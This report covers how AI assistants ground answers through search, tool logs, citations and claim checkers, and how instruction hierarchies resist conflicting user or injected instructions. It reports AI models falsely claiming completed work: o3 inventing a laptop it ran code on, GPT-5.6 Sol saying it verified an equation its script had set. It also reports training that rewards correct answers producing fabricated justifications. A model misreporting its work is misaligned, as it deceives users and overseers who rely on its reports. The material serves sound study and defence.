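In 2025, OpenAI measured the effect of search on GPT-5 with three tests that check the individual claims in long answers. The rates below are for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
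|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most on FActScore, where the model made the most errors without it. The highest error rate on that test was 37.7% without browsing. With browsing, no model exceeded 5.7%, although OpenAI left two of the seven models out of that comparison.

Errors were more common in real use. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect even with browsing, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% of claims and 22.0% of responses.

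Newer models have replaced all of these, and OpenAI has since changed its main test of hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. But neither card's section on hallucinations compares results with and without browsing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better search and how much from better models.

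Searching the web also carries a risk of its own, because pages can contain hidden instructions aimed at the model.

### Letting the model choose what to read

With search as a tool, the model can read a result and search again if something is missing, instead of answering from a single search. Fischer and colleagues compared the two approaches in Munin, their open-source assistant for research groups that want to keep their papers on their own computers. They used 199 questions about biology papers in the collection and three models small enough to run on one or two graphics cards.

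Munin's model can call about 45 tools, and in the full version of Munin it made roughly seven to nine calls per question. One tool reads a whole paper and must either quote the sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen3.6 35B | Qwen3.8 27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 33.7% | 38.7% | 40.7% |
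| One search, five results | 12.6% | 21.1% | 10.1% |
| Munin, local papers only | 70.4% | 66.3% | 48.2% |
| Munin, local papers and web | 86.9% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

Web access added 17, 21 and 8 percentage points for the three models. Most of the Qwen models' gain came from questions they had previously declined to answer. Qwen3.8 left 55 questions unanswered with local papers alone and answered 41 of them correctly once it could search the web.

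The comparison in the second row was uneven, so it is weaker evidence against ordinary retrieval than it appears. The single search supplied only five abstracts, which often omit the detail needed to answer a question, whereas Munin could read full papers. Given only the abstracts, the Qwen models declined to answer half to three quarters of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b usually ended its turn without answering. A single search can work very well when the supplied documents contain the answer, as was shown with GPT-5.4 by do Rosario and colleagues.

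Fischer and colleagues also measured grounding by having a small model check each claim in an answer against the passages retrieved for it, then averaging the share of supported claims over all answers. With Munin instead of the single search, this average rose from 0.290 to 0.627 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.282 to 0.540 for Qwen3.8. The share of answers with no supported claims fell from 38% to 3% for Qwen3.6 and from 27% to 7% for Qwen3.8. On gpt-oss-20b, only 21 questions had answers from both methods, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

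Even with Munin, only 20% of Qwen3.6's answers and 12% of Qwen3.8's had support for every claim. Some of the shortfall comes from the checker, which looks at one passage at a time and counts a claim as unsupported if it needs two. Fischer and colleagues think this explains most of the shortfall. They also point out that Munin never invented a citation to a local paper in 300 trials with made-up references. That result is reassuring about citations, but it doesn't show that the other claims in ordinary answers have support.

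Munin was also fairly good at recognising when its collection lacked an answer. The researchers removed the source papers for 50 questions and switched off web access. Each model then declined to answer between 80% and 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with the paper present. These percentages rest on only 20 to 32 questions per model.

The improvement in grounding did not show up in earlier runs because the logs omitted some of the passages the model had read, so the checker could not match claims to them. To measure grounding, an operator needs to record everything the tools return.

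### When training rewards only correct answers

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found that training can encourage a model to search and then ignore what it finds. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tools to search clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. For each exam question, the model had to write an evidence summary with numbered citations and then a final answer.

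The researchers first trained the model on 38,000 worked examples from a stronger model, filtered for correct answers and supported claims. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They rewarded one version only for correct final answers and required the other to support its claims as well.

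| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then reward with a faithfulness condition | 75.1% | 4.7% |

A claim counts as fabricated here if it has no citation or the cited passage does not support it. Some of these claims may still be true.

In one example, the model correctly recommended adding empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and heart disease, but justified this by saying that the drug had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths and only a 14% reduction in major events. The model had retrieved a treatment guideline but never looked up the trial. Because the recommendation was correct, a reward based only on the final answer would give this response full marks.

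Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones and confirmed that the model was relying on its weights. Accuracy fell by only 5.2 percentage points for the version rewarded for correct answers, compared with 16.6 points for the version with the faithfulness condition.

The condition works through the formula for the reward:

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]+0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}+0.2\,r_{\text{valid}}+0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

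r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The next factor is 1 if r_faith is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns credit only when its evidence passes. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from its citation. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is the average of these scores; otherwise it is −0.5. The last two terms reward relevant searches and penalise large numbers of searches, which stops the model from adding many citations on the chance that one will fit.

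Suppose a correct answer has three claims that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A reward based only on accuracy would be 1. Under the formula, the third claim fails, so the answer loses its accuracy credit and receives −0.25 before the last two terms. If the third claim scored 0.85 instead, the average score would be 0.85 and the reward would be 1 + 0.425 = 1.425.

Rewarding faithfulness separately from accuracy was less effective than making credit for accuracy depend on faithfulness, and it left 12.8% of claims fabricated. The model could still earn the larger reward, for accuracy, by guessing correctly.

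It is unclear how far these results apply to the large models most operators use. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model and got almost the same pattern (15.2%, 30.5% and 4.3%), but they tested nothing larger. The reward and the final test also measured nearly the same property, although GPT-5.5 judged the test answers and physicians broadly agreed with it. A supported explanation also may not be the reason the model chose its answer. An operator who rents a commercial model can't change its rewards, but can run the same check with irrelevant passages. If the shop replaces its returns policy with a page about gift cards and the assistant still gives a confident time limit, the model isn't using the policy.

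### Customer support with many documents and tools

Returning headphones takes three tool calls, but support work can be much more complicated. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests models at a simulated bank with 698 documents on its products, rules and procedures. The 97 tasks require an average of about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. Fifty-one of the tools appear only in the documents, so a model that doesn't find the right document can't perform the action. Another model plays the customer. A task succeeds only if the bank's records end up exactly as they should.

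In one task, a customer who has lost his wallet asks the bank to freeze a card. The model has to find the rules for that card and check his recent transactions, which together require it to cancel the card instead.

In March 2026, the best result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. When models were given exactly the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The models still failed most tasks, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Putting the entire collection into the context gave at best about 12%.

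Scores have since doubled. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' own run of the banking test, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The set-up may differ somewhat from the original, but that probably does not explain such a large improvement. The best models still fail about half the tasks, and would fail more if they had to succeed on every repeated attempt.

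The score can also miss ungrounded statements. It depends on the bank's records, so a model could quote a customer the wrong fee and still pass by carrying out the right action.

### Where tool use goes wrong

A model may fail to call a tool it needs. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. In about 4%, the assistant had accepted a customer's statement without checking it. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputed transactions, though the system had just shown one still under review. Many models credited his account anyway. The shop's assistant would make the same mistake if it took a customer's word that he had bought his headphones three weeks ago instead of checking the database.

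Wrong calls are more common. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many models considered only credit cards. Another 5% involved the right actions in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many models filed the dispute first because the customer had mentioned it first.

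A tool's inputs can be wrong too. Fischer and colleagues note that a model asked for a paper's DOI, a standard identifier for publications, will produce a plausible one if it does not know the real one. The worst outcome is a DOI that belongs to a different paper, because the tool then reads that paper accurately and nothing in the result shows that it is the wrong source. Munin therefore also accepts titles, since a person can spot a wrong title much more easily than a wrong DOI.

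Better tool descriptions prevent some of these errors. Bousetouane, whose company evaluates AI agents, blames ambiguous names, overlapping tools and missing input types for many wrong or skipped calls. For actions with consequences, a check inside the tool is safer. If the shop's refund tool rejects any order older than 30 days, a mistaken call to refund an older order does no harm.

A correct call can still lead to a wrong answer if the model misreads the result. Munin's reading tool must quote its evidence, but in about 9% of the cases where it gave an answer, it quoted real text and misinterpreted it. In the banking test, about 14.5% of failures came from products that affect one another. Some models recommended a savings account because a linked credit card increased its interest rate, although another account paid more without the card.

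The most troubling error is reporting an action that never happened. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, it defended them with invented details, such as the laptop it had supposedly used.

False claims about completed work have become less common but still occur. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used it to regenerate the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and predicted that it would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Inside the company, however, the same model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither. Its script had set the result to the expected value.

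OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, Sol also made four times as many misleading statements about its work as Astra did, including false reports of completed actions. OpenAI had chosen the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

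The software logs every tool call, so an operator can check the model's account of what it did. Munin uses its log to flag any web address or paper in an answer that does not appear in a tool result. The shop could likewise hold back a reply that promises a refund if the log contains no successful refund. To catch a wrong amount, the software would also have to compare the figure in the reply with the one in the log.

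## Citations and automatic checking of claims

The operator's staff can trace an answer through the log of tool calls, but customers never see that log. A citation lets customers check a statement by linking it to a page that should support it. If the shop's assistant writes "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days" and links the returns policy, a customer can read the rule there. But a model can also cite a page that doesn't support its statement. Someone has to compare the two, and software can do part of that work before the customer sees the answer.

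### When a source supports a statement

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for whether a statement is attributable to its sources. A statement s, made at time t, is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The reader may combine facts from the passages. For example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the paragraph never mentions his age.

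Many chat replies mean little on their own. For example, the meaning of "Yes, you have ten days left" depends on the customer's question and the date. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a reply's full meaning in context, which here might be that on 5 December the customer has ten days left to return his opened headphones.

Whether a source supports a claim can still depend on what the reader knows. If a source gives the running times of three films, it supports a claim about the total length of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy. The test also doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false statement can pass if an outdated page supports it.

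### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define two measures for a whole answer:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{all statements about the world}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

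Suppose the shop's assistant gives an answer with five statements and six citations.

| Statement | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days." | Returns policy | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "You can return faulty goods within a year." | Faulty goods | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Refunds take five working days." | Refunds, delivery charges | Yes | 1 of 2 |
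| "You need your order number." | Returns policy | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "We refund the postage." | Returns policy | No | 0 of 1 |

Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 80%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67%.

An assistant could raise its recall by linking every page of the shop's website after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. A statement with no citation counts against recall, even if it is obvious. Some statements need two citations. If one page covers returns by post and another covers returns in a branch, the statement "You can return goods by post or in any branch" needs both pages. Both citations count as correct because only the two together support the whole statement.

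### How systems produce citations

The simplest citation method is to number the passages in the prompt and tell the model to write a passage's number after each statement. The model generates this number like any other token, so it can cite the wrong passage.

Software can instead add citations to a finished answer by searching for a passage that supports each sentence. This works with any model, but if the answer says "30 days", the search will find the returns policy whether the model read it or guessed. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 comparison of the two methods that found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how many of those citations are correct.

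A stricter method ties each statement to exact words in the supplied text. Anthropic's citation feature, for example, returns the position of the supporting characters in the document. Other systems have the model select quotations first and write the answer from them. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document, which rules out invented quotations. The model can still misread a real quotation, as Munin's reading tool did in about 9% of its answers.

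A quotation can also mislead when the text around it is missing. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found this problem in 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracts that two research systems took from web pages. Both rates were low compared with the same systems' error rates when they wrote notes from several documents.

### Correct citations to pages the model did not use

A model may know from its training that many shops accept returns within 30 days, answer "30 days", and then cite the shop's returns policy because the number appears there. The citation is correct, but the policy had no influence on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. This is stricter than the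 definition of faithfulness used so far, which only requires an answer to agree with its documents.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered real Google questions with citations. The researchers then added a short phrase for which it had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so the model should not have cited that document for it.

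When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that were relevant to the question but that the model had not cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase. They show that the model often chose citations by matching words, but they do not mean that 57% of its ordinary citations were post-rationalised. The test is also valid only if adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer.

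Later work on the internal workings of such a model supports this. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found that whether a model cites a passage can be separated from whether it drew the statement from that passage.

The shop can check its assistant by changing the limit from 30 to 20 days in a test copy of the policy. If the assistant still answers "30 days" and cites the policy, its answer probably came from somewhere other than the policy.

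### What audits have found

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that wrote answers with citations (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat), putting 1,450 queries to each. Human annotators found an average citation recall of 51.5% and an average citation precision of 74.5%. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied sentences from web pages, and copied sentences are easy to support but may not address the question.

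SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers, found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports both results. Failure rates are higher per response than per statement because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of ten-statement responses would be fully supported.

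Research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report, have had mixed results. On a 2025 benchmark, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers reported much lower figures for 14 models. The cited pages supported between 24% and 77% of the claims that cited them, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest and GPT-5.4 at 48%. The pages were usually on topic, and more than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the models.

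The method probably accounts for some of the difference. When a citation came at the end of several sentences, the software applied it to all of them, and the model that judged the claims counted uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues calibrated this model on 50 to 100 examples but do not report how often its judgments matched people's.

As the limit on tool calls for searching rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models may confuse facts more easily when they have more pages to combine. Longer reports might also contain more sentences that share a citation, in which case part of the fall would come from how the software assigns citations.

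Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors through three open-source research systems, in which several models pass notes to one another. Models that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the model that assembled them. About 31% of that model's errors were claims that its notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing link or a claim based on a note without a source. Failed citations are therefore often due to poor record-keeping rather than invented facts. Instructing that model to avoid uncited notes, and giving it original extracts instead of rewritten notes, raised citation recall by 5%.

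The largest audits concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 summaries, which they split into 98,020 claims. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. According to one overview, for example, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its sources the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

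A newer audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. The researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and could check 12,175 statements against the pages cited for them. They estimate that 56.7% of these statements had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%), after correcting for errors in their checking software. One question came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

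The two audits don't show that the overviews became worse between spring and autumn, because they used different questions and different methods. About two thirds of the trending searches concerned sport or entertainment, while the health questions were often long and complicated. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page that an overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to each statement. The second method is closer to what a reader does when following a link.

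It still leaves out another 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If these count as unsupported, as they would under Liu and colleagues' definition, recall on the health questions was only about 40%.

Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews' medical answers against criteria written by physicians. They found no relationship between these grades and the share of statements supported by their citations. Overviews without citations scored about the same as the others. One possible reason is that the model that wrote the overviews answered mainly from its weights and added citations afterwards. The cited pages may also have been incomplete or out of date.

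### Checking claims one at a time

An operator can run a similar check on each draft before sending it. Min and colleagues helped to establish the approach in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a long text into atomic facts and measures the share of them that a chosen source supports. Suppose the draft is "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days and refund the postage." The software first splits it into claims about opened headphones, the time limit and the postage. It then finds evidence for each claim, either on the cited page or with a new search, and tests whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. The claim about postage fails, so the software can delete it, send it back for revision or flag it for staff.

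Mistakes can enter at each step. When Xu and colleagues had people check how their software had split 100 overviews into claims, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty. But the software had missed 273 facts, about 17% of those it should have found. Later steps cannot catch errors in claims that were never extracted.

People have also checked the verdicts on whether the evidence supports a claim. One of the checkers below comes from *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions.

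| Source | Checked by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 claims from AI Overviews | Same verdict on 98 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 100 statements on health | Same verdict on 81 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences from research reports | Same label, out of six, on 76% |
| *GANDR* | 148 legal claims | Caught 87.5% of doubtful claims; 80.2% of its flags were right |

The first result is impressive, but the annotators worked from the references the checker had matched to each claim, so they may have missed evidence it had overlooked. The legal result probably overstates the checker's performance too, because the checker had already flagged three quarters of the claims in the sample. In ordinary answers most claims pass, so the checker could miss a larger share of the doubtful claims.

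People don't always agree with one another either. In Pham and colleagues' work on step-by-step answers, pairs of trained annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three language models were unanimous on 79.2% of a much larger set of steps.

Whether to delete or flag a doubtful claim depends on which mistakes the checker makes. The health audit used HallOumi, a classifier with public weights, which rated 54 of the 100 statements as supported, while people rated 67 as supported. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people accepted a statement that HallOumi had rejected. HallOumi therefore caught 30 of the 33 unsupported statements but also rejected 16 of the 67 supported ones. An operator who deleted everything it rejected would lose about a quarter of the supported statements. Flagging avoids this loss but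 requires staff to review the flags, which is hard to arrange while a customer waits in a chat.

A support check also can't detect when a source is false. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a small question-answering system on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and planted false passages in its documents. The system had answered 30 questions correctly before the passages were planted, but afterward it got none of them right. It gave the planted answer to 14 of them, and 13 of those answers passed every check, including an entailment test.

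### Checking declared facts by rule

If the evidence is a set of database records, simple rules can replace the model that judges entailment. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) built such a checker for a program that recommends credit cards. Ordinary software chooses the cards, and a language model explains the choice. The model must also list its claims in a fixed format, with each claim's type and the records, names and numbers it relies on. Each claim must then pass four gates. The examples in the last column apply the gates to the shop.

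| Gate | Rule | A claim that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every cited record exists | It cites an order that the database did not return |
| Entities | Every name is on the list of allowed names | It names the HX-210, but the order is for the HX-200 |
| Numbers | Every number matches a recorded one exactly | It gives the price as $80 when the record has $79.90 |
| Claim type | The evidence is of the kind that the claim requires | It states a return deadline but cites only the price record |

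The software drops any claim that fails the check, but it can first send the errors back to the model for one try at fixing them. Gupta tested this with 150 explanations from each of three models, which had received the full evidence.

| Model | Claims that passed, before → after repair | Verified claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
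| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

Repair substantially helped only the weakest model. The other two produced fewer verified claims because they made fewer claims after receiving the errors. A second attempt did not clearly improve Sonnet's results. After repair, 97% to 100% of the rejected claims had failed the fourth gate, so the remaining errors were mostly citations of the wrong kind of record for the claim.

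The checker can reject a true claim. For example, it rejected "2400.0" because the record had "2400.00". When three people judged a sample of claims for the first three gates, their majority view matched the checker's on only 12 of 24 claims (kappa = 0.02).

The opposite error, passing a claim that should be blocked, is more serious for an operator. The gates check what the model declares, not the sentences the customer reads. In one case the model declared no names or numbers, so the claim passed even though its text contained an undeclared phrase. An operator could reduce this risk by extracting names and numbers from the text itself. For a simple answer, such as the date of an order, it could also fill in a fixed template instead of using generated text. Gupta did not compare the system with templates.

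The rules check a typical explanation with 14 claims in about 16 microseconds or less, and they always give the same verdict for the same input. GPT-4o was a poor substitute for the rules. When it compared pairs of explanations without access to the evidence, it chose the one shown first 83% of the time.

### Removing claims to reach a chosen reliability

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality in 2024. Unlike these checkers, it gives operators a figure for how often the answers that pass will be free of errors. The method gives each claim a confidence score, which can come from any source, such as how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question repeatedly. It then removes every claim that scores below a threshold set during calibration.

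The operator collects n example questions, generates an answer to each, and has people mark which claims are correct. For answer i, let Rᵢ be the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if there was none. To make an error in at most a share α of answers, sort these n values from lowest to highest and take as the threshold q the value in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

For each new answer, the software keeps only the claims that score above q. The guarantee is then

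$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct})\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

With 19 examples and a target of 90%, k is 18, so q is the 18th-lowest of the 19 values. A new answer still contains an error only if one of its false claims scores above q. If the new question is of the same kind as the examples, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it takes one of the first 18 is 18/20, or 90%. The argument works even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the threshold and cause more claims to be deleted.

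This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the examples and the new question were equally likely to have come in any order. The assumption fails if the shop calibrates on summer questions and customers then ask about Christmas gifts. A new model or returns policy can also break it, and the shop would then have to collect and mark new examples.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions. If four fifths of the questions are about returns and the rest are about repairs, an overall rate of 90% could mean 98% for returns and 58% for repairs.

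The filter also removes some correct claims. Suppose q is 0.75 and a draft contains three claims: that the shop accepts opened headphones back (0.95), that the customer needs his order number (0.70) and that the shop refunds the postage (0.40). The filter removes the false claim about postage, but also the true one about the order number. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the filter kept most of the original output at guarantees of 80% to 90%. Stricter targets remove more and require more marked answers. A target of 99% needs at least 99, because with fewer the only safe rule is to delete everything.

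An answer counts as correct even if the filter removes all its claims, so an operator also has to measure how much the filter leaves. The remaining claims can also mislead, for example if the filter removes the 30-day limit on returns but keeps the claim that the shop accepts opened headphones back.

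## Why instructions do not reliably govern answers

An answer can pass every factual check and still break the operator's rules. For example, a reply can state the correct 30-day limit but run to eight sentences when the system prompt allows two. Instructions make a reply that follows the rules more likely, but how much more likely depends on the model, the rule and what the customer writes.

### One sequence of tokens

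The system prompt, the customer's messages and any retrieved passages reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark each part's start and source. These markers affect the probabilities of later tokens, as all tokens do, but no separate program gives the system prompt priority over the customer's messages. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that models have no built-in mechanism for separating instructions from data or ranking instructions by source. A model can therefore mistake text in a retrieved page for an instruction.

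*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. An ordinary operating system checks permissions in code each time a program tries to open a file, so a program without permission can't open it, however the request is worded.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt ranks first, then the user's messages, then text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a bot that its operator has set up as a car salesman should speak Spanish if a customer asks. If the customer tells it to sell him a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

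The training needs examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, a language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into those parts. The researchers place the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and train the chat model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For conflicting instructions, the chat model learns to give the answer it would have given if it had not seen the lower-ranked instruction. If a shop limits answers to two sentences and a customer demands ten, the training answer has two.

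Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to kinds of attack absent from the training data improved by up to 34%. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt alone worked much less well. However, the model trained on the hierarchy refused more harmless requests in two tests that used requests designed to resemble attacks.

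OpenAI has since added a level, so that the company's own rules rank above the operator's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ideal behaviour formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that the i-th source in the ranking would accept. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\varnothing\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

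Suppose the shop limits replies to two sentences. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the model can still choose any French reply of at most two sentences. If a customer asks for ten sentences, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the shop's limit stands. If the same customer asks for both French and ten sentences, a literal reading of the formula would discard the request for French too, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to one instruction at a time.

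Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini with reinforcement learning on simple rules that code can check, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. A second model searched for user messages that would make GPT-5 mini break these rules, and adapted the messages as GPT-5 mini improved. Average compliance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows results for some of the individual tests.

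| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rule against the user's request | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI's rule against the user's request | 84% | 95% |
| OpenAI's rule against the operator's | 86% | 86% |
| Attacks that human testers adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The first row matters most to a shop, and it shows that the operator still loses one conflict in twenty. The last row suggests that the training made ordinary replies slightly less appealing.

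### How well models keep to the system prompt

Early independent tests found the hierarchy very weak. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with two contradictory rules. The system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. The models followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the two rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-4o averaged 40.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 45.8%.

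Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 models and settings on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, running each conflict five times. Compliance with the system prompt averaged 84.6% in these conflicts and 96.6% when there was no conflict. Among the twelve models with detailed results, compliance in conflicts ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT-5.4.

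The gap between the two tests' results is larger than the actual progress, because the tests differ in more than the age of their models. In the newer test, many system prompts forbid something the user asks for, such as a word or a topic. In the older test, both sides have a legitimate preference about format, and the user sets the task.

Compliance also varied with the type of rule.

| What the system prompt restricts or requires | Average compliance, 32 models |
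|---|---|
| Topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| The inputs of a tool call | 91.5% |
| Format, wording and language | 84.5% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
| Which tools the model may call | 71.0% |

Within the fourth row, compliance was only 68.7% when the system prompt required certain details and the user asked to leave them out. A shop's assistant might therefore avoid disparaging competitors more reliably than it keeps a required warning about the 30-day limit in its answers. Compliance was lowest, at 53.2%, for rules that prohibited all tool calls.

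These averages don't measure whether putting a rule in the system prompt makes models more likely to follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested this on eight models with 41 pairs of contradictory rules. One condition put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, while another put both in the user's message. Moving a rule to the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B and by about 20 points in two other models. But it lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points in two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, and had no clear effect in the remaining two. Operators using one of the three models where compliance fell may get better results by repeating important rules next to the customer's message.

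According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model that reasons before it answers can fail in three ways when another instruction conflicts with the deployer's rule. It may overlook the rule, identify both instructions but rank them wrongly, or reach the right conclusion and then write a reply that ignores it. A deployer who can read the model's reasoning can sometimes tell which failure occurred. A clearer rule might fix the first two, but the third calls for a check on the reply itself.

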